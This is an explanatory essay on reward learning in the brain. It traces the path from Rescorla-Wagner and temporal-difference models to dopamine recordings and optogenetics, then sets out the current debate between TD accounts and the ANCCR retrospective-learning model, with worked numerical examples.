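Ivan Pavlov found that an animal comes to respond to a neutral cue, such as a sound, if food regularly follows it. Researchers at first assumed that closeness in time was enough to produce such learning. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) credits Leon Kamin's experiments of the late 1960s with ruling this out. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes a typical version. A rat learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then presents the light together with a sound, and food follows as before. The rat still treats the light as a sign of food but behaves as if the sound predicted nothing, even though food followed it every time. Psychologists call this effect blocking, because what the rat already knows about the light blocks learning about the sound.

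In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule that explains blocking. Each cue has an associative strength V, a number for how strongly the animal expects the reward after it. On each trial, the strength of every cue present changes by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here λ is the greatest total strength that the reward can support, and ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present. The constant α depends on how noticeable the cue is, β depends on the reward, and their product acts as a learning rate. If αβ is 0.2 and λ is 1, the light's strength rises from 0 to 0.2, 0.36 and 0.49 over the first three trials and eventually approaches 1. When the sound is added to the light, the total is already 1, so the term in brackets is zero and the sound gains nothing. If a rat instead met both cues together from the start, each would end up with a strength of about 0.5.

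The rule also implies that a larger meal should restore learning. If the food doubles, so that λ is 2, the error is 1 and the sound gains 0.2 on the first trial. Experimenters have found that changing the amount of a reward undoes blocking. Changing its sensory properties also undoes blocking, which is harder to explain with a rule that represents the reward as a single number.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule is gradient descent on half the squared prediction error, the same loss and kind of step as in the one-weight unit described earlier. But Rescorla and Wagner inferred the error from behaviour, and nobody had found it in a brain, so a critic could still say that they had only redescribed how animals learn.

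The rule also treats each trial as a single moment, so it cannot predict when during the trial the animal should expect food. It cannot explain second-order conditioning, in which an animal starts to respond to a new cue because that cue precedes one that already predicts food. No food arrives on those trials, so the rule predicts no increase in the new cue's strength.

### The temporal-difference error

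In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the rule to learning from moment to moment. In their algorithm, temporal-difference (TD) learning, the quantity to predict is value, the total future reward expected from a situation, with later rewards usually counted for less. If γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less, the value at time t is the average of

r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …

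where r is the reward at each step. An animal that waited for all of these rewards before correcting its prediction would have to remember which connections to change. TD learning avoids the wait because values at neighbouring moments should agree. The value now should equal the reward that comes next plus the discounted value of the following moment. Any disagreement is the TD error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

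The algorithm then adds a fraction of δ to V(now). The target for this correction is itself partly an estimate, so TD learning is not exact gradient descent on a fixed loss. Its estimates still converge on the true values under certain conditions.

Suppose an animal sees a cue, waits through a delay and then gets juice worth 1. For simplicity, γ is 1, and the learning rate is 0.5. The cue comes at unpredictable times, so the value just before the cue stays at 0. All other values start at 0.

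On the first trial, nothing surprising happens until the juice arrives, when δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. The value of the delay rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the start of the delay is better than expected, with an error of 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so the value of the cue rises to 0.25. The juice now produces an error of only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. On the third trial, the cue also produces an error, because it takes the animal from a moment worth 0 to one worth 0.25.

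| Trial | Error when the cue appears | Error when the delay begins | Error when the juice arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The errors on every trial add up to 1, the size of the reward. Learning moves the error from the juice to the earliest event that predicts it. The cue still produces an error after long training because the animal cannot predict when the cue will come. If the experimenter now withholds the juice, the error at the moment it was due is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. With γ at 0.9 instead of 1, the error shifts in the same way, but at the cue it levels off at 0.81 because the juice is two steps away.

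### Recordings from monkeys

Earlier evidence had already linked dopamine with reward. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong its effects, rats will press a bar to stimulate the pathways that carry it, and animals given drugs that block its receptors learn more slowly to press a bar for food. These findings don't show what information dopamine cells carry, so Schultz's group recorded the electrical impulses of single dopamine cells in awake monkeys.

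The cells fired in a short burst when a monkey touched a piece of apple or got a drop of juice, but not when it got a puff of air on the hand or salty water in the mouth. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most cells fired just after the reward. After several days, once the monkey had learned to reach as soon as the light appeared, the cells fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. When a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the cells fired below their normal rate at the time the juice would have come. This drop came more than a second after the light, and nothing in between had marked when the juice was due.

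These are the same changes as in the worked example, with the cells' ordinary firing rate representing an error of zero. Because a cell cannot fire a negative number of impulses, it represents a negative error by firing less than usual. Schultz and colleagues simulated a cue that came 20 time steps before a reward, and the model's error changed over training in the same way as the cells' activity. Each of the responses appeared in only 55 to 80% of the dopamine cells in the original study. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, other laboratories have since replicated the basic finding across different tasks, species and recording methods.

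The dip shows that the cells do more than detect rewards, since a simple detector would do nothing when no reward came. To fall silent at the right moment, a cell must receive a prediction that includes the time of the reward. For the model, Schultz and colleagues assumed that the brain represents a light separately at each delay after it appears, with an adjustable weight for each delay, but they acknowledged that virtually nothing was known about how the brain does this.

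They also say that to use the algorithm, a brain would need a measure of reward, a signal for the change in predicted reward, a place to add the two, and connections that carry the resulting error to the synapses that make the prediction. Recordings of dopamine cells alone could not show that any synapse used the error, or how the cells computed it.

### Creating an error artificially

If dopamine bursts cause learning, an artificial burst should produce learning where it would not normally occur. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, tested this with blocking, because the theory attributes the failure to learn to a missing prediction error. They used optogenetics, which makes chosen cells respond to light. A virus made the dopamine cells of genetically modified rats light-sensitive, and an optical fibre delivered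 flashes to the ventral tegmental area (VTA), one of the main dopamine regions of the midbrain.

Over 14 or 15 sessions, the rats learned that they could get sugar water from a port while a 30-second sound played. For the next four days, a flashing lamp accompanied the sound, and the sugar water stayed the same. In the experimental group, each delivery of sugar water also triggered one second of stimulation at 20 pulses per second. One control group received the same stimulation between trials. A second control group, without the genetic modification, received the light pulses along with the sugar water. The next day, Steinberg and colleagues presented the lamp alone and measured how much more time the rats spent at the port than they had just before the lamp came on.

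On the first trial, the experimental rats spent significantly more time at the port than either control group. The Rescorla-Wagner rule may explain why. The sound already predicts the sugar, so the prediction error without stimulation is zero. If stimulation adds an error of 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.2, the lamp's associative strength rises by 0.1. If the stimulation comes between trials, the lamp's strength stays at zero.

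The evidence from the blocking test is weaker than its fame suggests. Averaged over all three test trials, the difference between groups just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055). Ordinary blocking, tested in a preliminary experiment without stimulation, showed the opposite pattern, with a clear difference over the three trials but not on the first. Stronger support comes from tests in which the researchers replaced the sugar with water or withheld it. Rats normally visit the port less when this happens. Rats that received stimulation when the sugar was due also visited less than before, but still much more than the controls did. In the test without any reward, the difference persisted the next day, when the rats received no stimulation either.

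Steinberg and colleagues also tested whether stimulation had made the sugar more valuable. They paired stimulation with one of two flavours of sugar water and found that the rats did not come to prefer that flavour. This rules out that explanation but does not fit easily with the TD equation, in which adding 0.5 to the error has the same effect on earlier cues as adding 0.5 to the reward. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports later rat experiments that added to this difficulty. Cues that preceded dopamine stimulation did not themselves become valuable. Instead, the rats learned which event followed each cue, whether or not that event was a reward.

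Other interventions fit the standard account better. Dudhabhate and Costa cite experiments in which briefly silencing dopamine cells had the same effect as a natural negative error. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes an experiment in which monkeys saw two pictures, one followed by juice and the other by juice plus optical stimulation of dopamine cells. The cells came to respond more strongly to the second picture, and within 20 to 25 repetitions the monkeys preferred it. So there is good causal evidence that dopamine bursts drive learning, but it is less certain that what animals learn from them is always a value.

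### Different cells expect different amounts

Standard TD learning predicts the average reward. An animal facing an even chance of 0 or 10 drops of juice would learn to expect 5, just like an animal that always got 5. Distributional reinforcement learning, a machine-learning method, keeps many predictions, from pessimistic to optimistic, which together describe the range of outcomes. It can at least double the performance of some deep-learning systems. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, asked whether dopamine cells also keep many predictions.

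The algorithm changes TD learning only by letting each predictor weight positive and negative errors differently. With an even chance of 0 or 10 drops, a predictor that weights both kinds of error equally settles at 5, where errors of +5 and −5 cancel out. If positive errors count three times as much as negative ones, the prediction V settles where 3 × (10 − V) = V, which gives 7.5. If negative errors count three times as much, it settles at 2.5. A reward of 5 drops would then produce a negative error in the optimistic predictor and a positive error in the pessimistic one.

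Dabney and colleagues looked for this pattern in recordings from the VTA of mice. In one task, the mice received one of seven amounts of liquid at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. For each cell, the researchers estimated the reversal point, the amount at which its response changed from a dip to a burst. The lowest reversal point fell between the two smallest rewards and the highest between the two largest. If every cell predicted the average, the reversal points should all have been about the same. When the mice received 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 cells fired significantly above their baseline and 10 fired significantly below it. Noise is unlikely to explain these differences, because reversal points estimated from half the trials predicted those from the other half (correlation of 0.58).

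In a second task, three odours signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of a reward. An optimistic cell should respond to the 50% odour nearly as strongly as to the 90% odour, while a pessimistic cell's response to it should be closer to its response to the 10% odour. Of 31 cells, 10 were significantly optimistic and 9 significantly pessimistic, compared with about 3 in total expected by chance. Both kinds occurred in the same animal.

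The theory also predicted that cells that respond more steeply to positive errors than to negative ones should have higher reversal points, just as the predictor with the threefold weight on gains settled at 7.5. Dabney and colleagues found this correlation across all the mice and within the single mouse that supplied the most cells. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* summarizes the results, noting that the diversity among cells was informative enough to reconstruct the range of rewards from their activity, but that the results do not explain how the differences between cells arise. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a similar pattern in single cells of the primate anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region.

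Because of an algorithm, researchers looked for something here that a list of cells and connections would not have suggested. Without it, they could easily have dismissed the differences between dopamine cells as noise. The result also bears on the problem that several objectives can fit the same behaviour. Weighting positive and negative errors unequally amounts to using an asymmetric loss, and a different prediction minimises each such loss, so the recordings can help to tell the losses apart. Critics of scalar reward have proposed that the brain keeps separate scores for food and water. The recordings don't show this, since all the predictions in these tasks concerned amounts or chances of one liquid.

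### A circuit that computes the difference

To compute the TD error, dopamine cells need a signal of how predicted reward is changing. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, an October 2025 preprint, Campbell, Ra and colleagues identified a circuit that can supply this signal. The work comes from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, which also took part in the distributional study. The circuit connects dopamine cells with the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, a larger region that receives much of the dopamine cells' output. It involves D1 cells, which are striatal cells that carry one of the main types of dopamine receptor.

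Water activates many parts of a thirsty mouse's brain, which makes it hard to isolate the contribution of one circuit. The team therefore replaced the water with optical stimulation of the dopamine axons (the fibres that carry the cells' impulses) in the nucleus accumbens, which the mice received after smelling an odour. Mesa (2026) reports in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* that, over training, the D1 cells became more active in response to the odours that predicted stimulation. The dopamine cells gradually developed the activity pattern of a TD error. An artificial dopamine signal in one part of the striatum was thus enough to teach the circuit a prediction.

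The researchers then stimulated the D1 cells directly. The dopamine cells fired a burst, followed by delayed inhibition. Uchida told Mesa that the result was "really unexpected", because D1 cells are inhibitory and connect directly to dopamine cells.

A burst followed by inhibition amounts to subtraction. Suppose the activity of the D1 cells represents the current value, and each unit of activity adds 1 to the dopamine signal immediately and subtracts 1 a step later. The dopamine signal is then V(now) − V(one step ago). If D1 activity rises from 0 to 1, stays there for three steps and drops back to 0, the dopamine signal over those four steps is 1, 0, 0 and −1. In the first step, there is no delayed inhibition to offset the burst. In the next two, the new excitation and the delayed inhibition cancel, and in the last, only the inhibition is left. Dopamine cells wired this way respond to changes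 in value but not to a steady level.

The relative strength of the two phases sets the discount factor. If each unit of value adds 0.9 at once and subtracts 1 a step later, the circuit computes 0.9 × V(now) − V(one step ago), which is the TD error with γ = 0.9 until a reward arrives and adds its own term. If value climbs from 0.81 to 0.9 to 1 as the juice gets closer, the signal is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 and then 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, so an expected approach to reward produces no error. When the juice is due, value drops to 0 and the circuit contributes −1, which the juice cancels by adding 1. If no juice comes, the −1 remains and the cells' firing dips. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the balance between the two phases determines how steeply an animal discounts later rewards, which could help explain why some individuals are more impulsive than others.

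The researchers also applied different patterns of stimulation to the D1 cells of mice that had never been trained with odours or stimulation. The mice's dopamine cells fired according to the TD error of each pattern. The subtraction therefore did not have to be learned in the task, which is what Campbell and colleagues mean by "hardwired". The mice had presumably been eating and drinking all their lives, though, so the experiment cannot rule out an earlier role for experience. If the wiring is innate, it supports the idea that genes supply the machinery for learning while experience supplies the predictions, and the circuit's learning rule is hard to separate from its innate layout.

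Researchers outside the laboratory were impressed but had reservations. Kauê Costa, co-author of the historical review, told Mesa that reward learning may not need the higher brain areas usually thought to be involved. But he pointed out that the study measured facial expressions after odour training. Evidence that stimulation changes an animal's choices would make a stronger case that these two cell types are the minimum circuit. Other brain regions could also have contributed, because the mice were awake. It is unclear how far the findings apply to mice behaving naturally.

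Vijay Namboodiri of the University of California, San Francisco, accepts that the experiments locate a circuit basis for the computation, but he does not think they "totally rule out" his own theory, in which dopamine signals whether a meaningful event is causally connected to a recent one. His theory also involves a difference between the values of the current and previous states, so finding a subtraction does not show which theory is right. Distinguishing them requires experiments for which they predict different dopamine signals.

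### What the error signal leaves unexplained

Nathaniel Daw of Princeton told Mesa that it is still unclear how the brain determines the value of a reward. The TD equation takes that value, r, as given, so something outside the error calculation must supply it. Schultz and colleagues defined reward by its effects on behaviour and noted that an animal's internal state can change the value it assigns to the same stimulus. Dudhabhate and Costa cite a later finding that lowering the value of a particular reward immediately reduces the dopamine response to it. A complete account of the circuit could therefore explain how a thirsty mouse learns that an odour predicts water without explaining why the mouse values water.

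In Uchida's experiment, stimulation of the dopamine axons replaced water as the reward, and the circuit learned to predict the stimulation even though the mouse gained nothing it needed. The TD algorithm works with any source of the reward signal r, just as AlphaZero's learning procedure would work if its engineers had given it +1 for losing.

Daw also asked where the error signals go and how different brain areas use them. It matters which dopamine cells one studies, because cells that project to different regions have different activity patterns. Dudhabhate and Costa conclude that the pathway from the VTA to the nucleus accumbens and neighbouring parts of the striatum shows the reward prediction error most clearly. Even there, a TD model has to specify what situation the animal believes it is in. *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*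 (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) examined dopamine in mice when a cue became a less reliable guide to reward. The journal's commentary, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), concludes that the responses fit TD errors once the model includes the animal's beliefs about what is happening and when.

Animals can also learn without reward. Edward Tolman and others showed long ago that animals exploring freely form associations they can use later. Uchida told Mesa that his group was not claiming that all reward learning depends on TD learning, or even on dopamine. Dudhabhate and Costa go further and say that findings such as dopamine-dependent learning without reinforcement may require an entirely different framework.

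## Mouse experiments that challenge the reward-error account of dopamine

Namboodiri's laboratory has done the most to develop a different framework. The laboratory's best evidence concerns the learning rate, whose value the TD equation does not specify.

### Learning from a tenth of the rewards

In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) played thirsty mice a brief tone about a second before giving them a drop of sugar water. Trials were on average 60 seconds apart for one group and 600 seconds apart for another. Both groups trained for about an hour a day, so the first had 50 trials a day and the second had six. The researchers counted a mouse as having learned once it began to lick between the tone and the sugar.

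Mice took 94 trials on average to learn at the 60-second interval and only 8.8 at the 600-second interval. Including the few seconds each trial lasts, total training time was about 100 minutes and 89 minutes respectively, a difference well within chance. Leaving out nine of every ten rewards therefore did not slow their learning. Dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, measured with a fluorescent sensor, followed the same pattern, with a response to the tone appearing after 36 trials at 60 seconds and 3.6 trials at 600 seconds.

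Further groups of mice needed 176 trials to learn when rewards were 30 seconds apart and 16.7 when they were 300 seconds apart. Between 30 and 600 seconds, the amount learned per reward rose in proportion to the time between rewards. This relationship did not hold at one hour, when the mice took 3.6 trials to learn rather than the 1.3 predicted by extrapolation. Mice that learned to fear a tone before a shock also needed a third as many trials when the interval was three times as long.

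Longer gaps also mean fewer rewards a day, more time in the apparatus without a reward, and fewer sounds, and any of these might speed up learning. Burke and colleagues tested each of these. Mice given only six trials a day at 60-second intervals learned no more from each trial than mice given 50, even if they stayed in the apparatus for another 55 minutes afterwards. Playing irrelevant tones about once a minute during the 600-second gaps did not slow learning. When the researchers added unannounced drops of chocolate milk to those gaps, mice took 12 trials to learn about the sugar, not the roughly 27 expected from the overall rate of rewards. The speed of learning seems to depend mostly on the time between rewards of the same kind.

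One experiment separated the timing of rewards from the timing of tones. The tone came every 60 seconds, but sugar followed it only half the time. These mice needed 45 rewards to learn, about half as many as mice that got sugar every time. Halving the number of rewards doubled the time between them, and the mice learned about twice as much from each one. When sugar followed only one tone in ten, the dopamine response appeared after a median of five rewards, close to the four needed at 600-second intervals. Two of the ten mice in the half-rewarded group developed dopamine responses to the tone but never learned to lick when they heard it.

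### Would a variable learning rate rescue TD learning?

A TD learner with a fixed learning rate cannot produce these results, because its progress depends on the number of rewards. If we treat the tone and the short delay as one step and set the value of the sugar to 1, the value of the tone after n rewards is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ, where α is the learning rate. Suppose a mouse starts to lick when this value reaches 0.5. Learning in 94 trials then requires a rate of 0.0074. At that rate, the value is only 0.06 after nine trials, yet the mice with 600-second gaps had learned by then. Their learning would require a rate of about 0.076, ten times as high.

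In some versions of TD learning, the gap between trials can acquire value. A long wait without reward lowers that value, so the tone then produces a larger error. Burke and colleagues simulated a model of this kind with many combinations of settings, but even the best combination needed more total training time as the gaps grew longer.

Burke and colleagues also tested the obvious fix to the TD model, which is to let the learning rate grow with the time between rewards. This greatly improved the fit to the mice's behaviour. A statistical comparison still favoured their own model, ANCCR, by about 16 to 1, though the odds against the original TD model had been far larger. The modified model still needed somewhat more training time at longer intervals, and it did not reproduce the final size of the dopamine response to the tone.

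Burke and colleagues object that the repair is ad hoc. TD learning updates its values at every moment, so it gives no reason to tie the learning rate to the last reward of the same kind. The objection to the explanation is fair, though a brain might use such a rate for reasons that the TD equation leaves out.

A second result is harder to reconcile with TD learning by changing the learning rate. In the worked example, withholding the juice on the second trial would have produced an error of −0.5, when the cue's error was still zero. The drop in dopamine at a missed reward should therefore appear no later than the burst at the cue. In the half-rewarded mice, the burst appeared after 25 missed rewards and the drop only after 107. The whole delay is unlikely to be explained by drops being smaller and harder to detect than bursts, since the burst had reached 95% of its final size before the drop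 reached half of its own. Burke and colleagues accept that a modified TD model might account for the delay if it learned the timing of a reward only after learning that the cue predicts it.

### Looking back from the reward

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor, Namboodiri and colleagues, 2022) introduced ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), short for adjusted net contingency for causal relations. It starts from the idea that an animal surrounded by sights and sounds has too much to predict, and that because rewards are rare, it is easier to wait for one and then search memory for what came before it.

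In the model, every event leaves a memory trace that fades. When a reward arrives, the animal checks the trace of each cue and updates p(cue|reward), the share of rewards that the cue preceded. Meanwhile, it keeps running estimates of how often cues and rewards occur overall. These show how often a cue would precede a reward by chance. To decide what to do when it next meets the cue, the animal needs the opposite quantity, p(reward|cue), the chance that a reward will follow. Bayes' rule supplies it:

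p(reward|cue) = p(cue|reward) × p(reward) / p(cue)

Suppose a mouse hears 20 tones in an hour and gets 10 drops of sugar, eight of them just after a tone. Looking back from the rewards, the chance that a tone came just before, p(cue|reward), is 0.8. Rewards are half as common as tones, so the chance of a reward after a tone is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Counting forward from the tones gives the same answer, because sugar followed eight of the 20. The two ways of learning differ when the experimenter changes the arrangement. The table shows what happens if the mouse then hears 20 more tones without sugar or instead gets 10 more drops without a tone.

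| Experience so far | Share of rewards that followed a tone | Rewards per tone | Chance of reward after a tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| First hour, then 20 tones without sugar | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| First hour, then 10 drops without a tone | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

Tones without sugar lower the mouse's expectation but leave the backward-looking memory intact, because the animal updates that memory only when a reward arrives. Sugar without tones weakens the memory but leaves the expectation intact.

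The model then subtracts what chance would produce from the forward and backward measures, combines them, and adjusts the result for other possible causes. If the association passes a threshold, the animal treats the cue as a cause of the reward. According to Jeong and colleagues, dopamine signals that an event is a "meaningful causal target", something whose causes are worth learning. Sugar is such a target from the start, and a tone can become one.

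The effect of the interval between rewards follows from Bayes' rule. The formula is reliable only if all its terms cover the same stretch of the past. An animal would go wrong if it combined an hour's memory of what preceded rewards with the rates of tones and rewards over the last minute. The overall rates change a little at every moment, by a small learning rate α₀ in each time step dt, while the backward-looking memory changes only at rewards. If I is the time between rewards, the two cover the same period when the learning rate at each reward is

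α = 1 − (1 − α₀)^(I/dt)

which is close to α₀ × I/dt when α is small. With the settings that best fitted the mice of Burke and colleagues, α₀ was 0.00004 and a step lasted 0.2 seconds. The learning rate per reward is then 0.013 at the 60-second interval and 0.11 at the 600-second interval, about nine times as high. At one hour it is 0.51, when strict proportion would give 0.72. The formula therefore bends in the right direction at very long intervals, although this shortfall alone seems too small to turn the expected 1.3 trials into 3.6.

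### The tests of 2022

Jeong and colleagues reported that their model, like TD learning, reproduces classic findings such as blocking. To distinguish the two, they designed eleven tests for which the models predict different results. They measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, where the evidence for reward prediction errors is strongest.

In the simplest test, mice that had never taken part in an experiment received sugar at unpredictable times, every 12 seconds on average. The dopamine response to sugar grew in every mouse as the test went on. TD learning predicts that it should shrink, because the first drops are the most surprising and the mouse then comes to expect sugar in that place. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so it is hard to argue that they first had to learn that sugar was good. The response was also larger after a longer wait, whereas TD learning predicts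 a larger error when a reward comes early.

In another test, mice that had learned to expect sugar three seconds after the start of a tone had to wait nine seconds instead. If each second of delay reduces value by a tenth, the tone's value should fall from 0.73 to 0.39. The mice soon adjusted their licking, but the dopamine response to the tone did not change significantly. When the sugar stopped altogether, the response to the tone persisted long after the mice had stopped licking. This is expected if the response depends on a memory that changes only when a reward arrives.

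In another experiment, the researchers gave mice two cues in sequence before the sugar and interfered with the supposed teaching signal by suppressing dopamine cells from the second cue until the reward. In a TD simulation with suppression this strong, no learning occurred and the first cue came to produce a large negative error. But every mouse learned the task, and the first cue came to produce a positive response.

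These results make a strong case against the textbook version of TD learning, but a weaker one against the wider family of TD models. Jeong and colleagues found no sign that the dopamine response moves gradually backwards from the reward to the cue, but an earlier study by Amo and colleagues had reported such a shift. Jeong and colleagues also concede that they cannot rule out every TD model, because theorists can define a model's states (the situations into which it divides an animal's experience) however they like.

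### The reply from the TD side

Qian and colleagues, from Uchida's laboratory and its collaborators at Harvard, used that freedom to explain a result that had been presented as support for ANCCR. Their mice learned that one odour, A, led to water 75% of the time. The researchers then doubled the number of rewards. For some mice, the extra water came without warning, and for others a new odour, C, came before it. The mice that got no warning licked less after odour A, and their dopamine response to it fell greatly. In the mice that smelled odour C, licking after odour A did not change, and the dopamine response to A fell much less.

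Suppose odour A raises the mouse's expectation from 0.1 to 0.7, a TD error of 0.6. If water may arrive at any moment, the gap between trials is worth more, perhaps 0.4, and the error shrinks to 0.3. If odour C always precedes the water, a mouse that smells nothing knows the water is still some seconds away, so the gap is worth less, say 0.2, and the error is 0.5.

The explanation depends on how the model represents the gap. A model with no states in the gap predicted no change in either group, while one with a perfect internal clock predicted a drop in both groups. Qian and colleagues had most success with a model that had two states, one for early in the gap and one for when the next trial may be about to start. In this model, the mouse grows steadily more confident that it is in the second state. The mice's licking supported this. In the sessions with unannounced water, they stopped licking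 after a third odour that signalled no reward, then slowly resumed as the next trial approached.

To address the concern that they had chosen the states to fit the answer, Qian and colleagues trained recurrent networks to predict value from the odours and rewards alone. In these networks, activity carries over from one moment to the next. The researchers used TD errors for the training and did not specify the states. The networks reproduced the main results and developed activity resembling the two states for the gap.

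Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of ANCCR's settings, and none gave the right pattern. It failed because odour A preceded half of the rewards in both groups, so an animal looking back from each reward would have found odour A equally often whether or not odour C announced the extra water.

### The answer from Namboodiri's group

Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues replied in a January 2026 preprint, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, arguing that the mice had generalised between the two odours. If a mouse treats A and C partly as "an odour that comes before water", every reward that follows either odour still confirms that association, while every reward that comes without one weakens it. With generalisation added, ANCCR can then produce the difference between the groups. In support, Jeong and colleagues point out that the mice in the Harvard experiment learned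 about odour C unusually fast.

The answer is plausible, but it adds an ingredient after the result was known, and the ANCCR side had made the same complaint about TD models. The preprint's new experiments are more persuasive. Mice first learned that each of two tones, A and B, led to sugar half the time. For some mice, the researchers then played only tone A, without sugar, until the mice stopped licking. For others, they mixed these trials with trials in which B still led to sugar. The researchers then stopped rewarding B as well, and finally restored the original arrangement.

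Mice that had heard tone A alone relearned it within a few trials, so the old memory had survived. Mice that had received sugar after tone B during the same period relearned A as slowly as they had learned it the first time, and 40% of them never relearned it. According to ANCCR, each reward that came without A weakened the memory that A had preceded rewards. When Jeong and colleagues suppressed dopamine cells for five seconds after those rewards, the mice relearned A quickly. This is causal evidence that dopamine released when one tone is rewarded affects the memory of another tone.

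Some prediction-error theories can also explain why the old memory survives. In these theories, an animal infers a new hidden context when rewards stop, and stores the new lesson separately from the old one. One such model predicted the difference between the two groups, because mice that still got rewards after B would not infer a new context and would overwrite what they knew about A. To test this, the researchers ran the two kinds of trial on separate days. Mice had five sessions of A without sugar before any sessions in which B led to sugar. Under the model, the old memory of A should have been safely stored by the time rewards returned. But the mice relearned A more slowly than B, as ANCCR predicted.

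The recurrent network favoured by Qian and colleagues also failed to reproduce the difference in relearning. But neither group has yet shown that its own model explains all the evidence better than the other's best model. Burke and colleagues did not include the two-state model in their comparison of learning at different intervals, and Qian and colleagues did not include generalisation in their version of ANCCR.

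A longer version of the Harvard experiment could help decide between ANCCR and the two-state TD model. With practice, mice should learn to tell odour A from odour C and generalise less between them. ANCCR predicts that the response to A will then fall towards the level seen with unannounced water, while the two-state TD model predicts that it will stay high. Qian and colleagues derived another prediction that could be tested in the same animals. If odour C came closer in time to its reward, the gap would become more valuable and the response to A should weaken. Generalisation between odours would not obviously have this effect.

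### Dopamine signals about actions and learning rates

Both sides assume that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens concerns rewards and what leads to them. Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) describe a dopamine signal in mice that encodes an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and the action expected of it in that situation. If a mouse turns left after a certain sound 80% of the time, a left turn after that sound produces an error of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, whether or not food follows. Learning from this error makes the turn more likely the next time, and the error shrinks as the habit forms.

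Such a rule would strengthen a bad habit as readily as a good one, so it could be useful only alongside another process that first makes the right action common. Learning from reward could be that process. This kind of signal therefore adds to the reward prediction error without replacing it. It is also one reason recordings from different dopamine cells may disagree.

Coddington and colleagues (2023) and Grima and colleagues (2026) develop a more radical proposal, that dopamine sets the learning rate. In the standard account, the change in a connection is a learning rate multiplied by the error that dopamine signals. In the alternative, dopamine supplies the rate, and some other signal determines the direction of the change. More dopamine would then speed up learning already under way but could not determine its direction.

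The two accounts differ most when a reward is fully expected. If dopamine signals the error, an artificial burst adds to an error of zero and produces learning, whereas if dopamine sets the learning rate, the burst multiplies an error of zero and produces none. Stimulation restored learning in the blocking experiment with rats, so dopamine cannot merely multiply a reward prediction error calculated elsewhere, though it could still multiply a different teaching signal. Burke and colleagues describe a model from Dudman's laboratory in which dopamine controls how fast an animal adjusts its actions directly, without learning values first. They also classify ANCCR as a learning-rate account, because dopamine determines whether backward-looking updates occur, but they note that the other models of this type do not explain why learning scales with the time between rewards.

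Results on missed rewards are just as hard to explain under the standard view. The 2026 preprint cites an experiment by Burwell and others in which removing the drop in dopamine at a missed reward made animals stop responding to the cue sooner. If the drop were the error that teaches the animal to expect less, removing it should have slowed this learning. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the drop normally keeps the animal from learning to associate the cue with frustration. But that explanation adds another association to the model, and it is hard to reconcile with the earlier silencing experiments, which supported the standard view.

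### Can a wider theory still fail?

Gershman and colleagues (2024) propose keeping the idea of a prediction error but broadening it. Researchers can keep the TD error but change their assumptions about what the animal believes about its situation. They can also propose that different cells signal errors about different things, including actions. The Harvard experiment, which Samuel Gershman also worked on, illustrates part of this strategy. The case for broadening the theory is that many results that contradict the original version contradict only its simplest assumptions about what the animal predicts and what information it uses.

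In some tasks, dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches an expected reward. These ramps seem to conflict with the reward-error account, because a fully predicted approach should produce no error. But the account could still explain them if the animal is unsure how far away the reward is. Each new sight or sound can then correct its estimate, which may produce a series of small errors.

Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, found that uncertainty about distance cannot fully explain dopamine ramps. They played mice an eight-second tone before giving them sugar. In some sessions the pitch changed steadily, indicating how close the sugar was, and in others it stayed constant. Ramps appeared only when the pitch changed and the gap between trials was short, averaging eight seconds. There were none when the same changing tone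 was used with gaps of 55 seconds. Mice running along a virtual corridor also showed ramps only with short gaps. ANCCR had predicted this effect because, in that model, memory traces fade faster when events come more often. A theory based on correcting uncertainty has to explain why the length of the gap matters when the tone carries the same information.

Widening the theory risks making it trivial in the way Bredenberg and Savin describe. If dopamine can signal an error about anything, and theorists can choose the animal's beliefs after seeing the data, no recording could count against the theory. The same applies to ANCCR if theorists can add whatever generalisation they need to fit the data. But particular versions can fail, and several already have. Qian and colleagues rejected several accounts of how mice represent the gap, and the results from sessions that separated tones A and B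 by days were evidence against the hidden-context models.

The recurrent networks could make the wider theory easier to refute, because a researcher can fix a network's design and training method on one experiment and apply them unchanged to the next. The failure to reproduce how mice relearned tone A counts against the theory because nobody had chosen the states by hand. If a recurrent network with settings fixed beforehand predicted learning speed across intervals from 30 to 600 seconds, that would be strong evidence for the theory.

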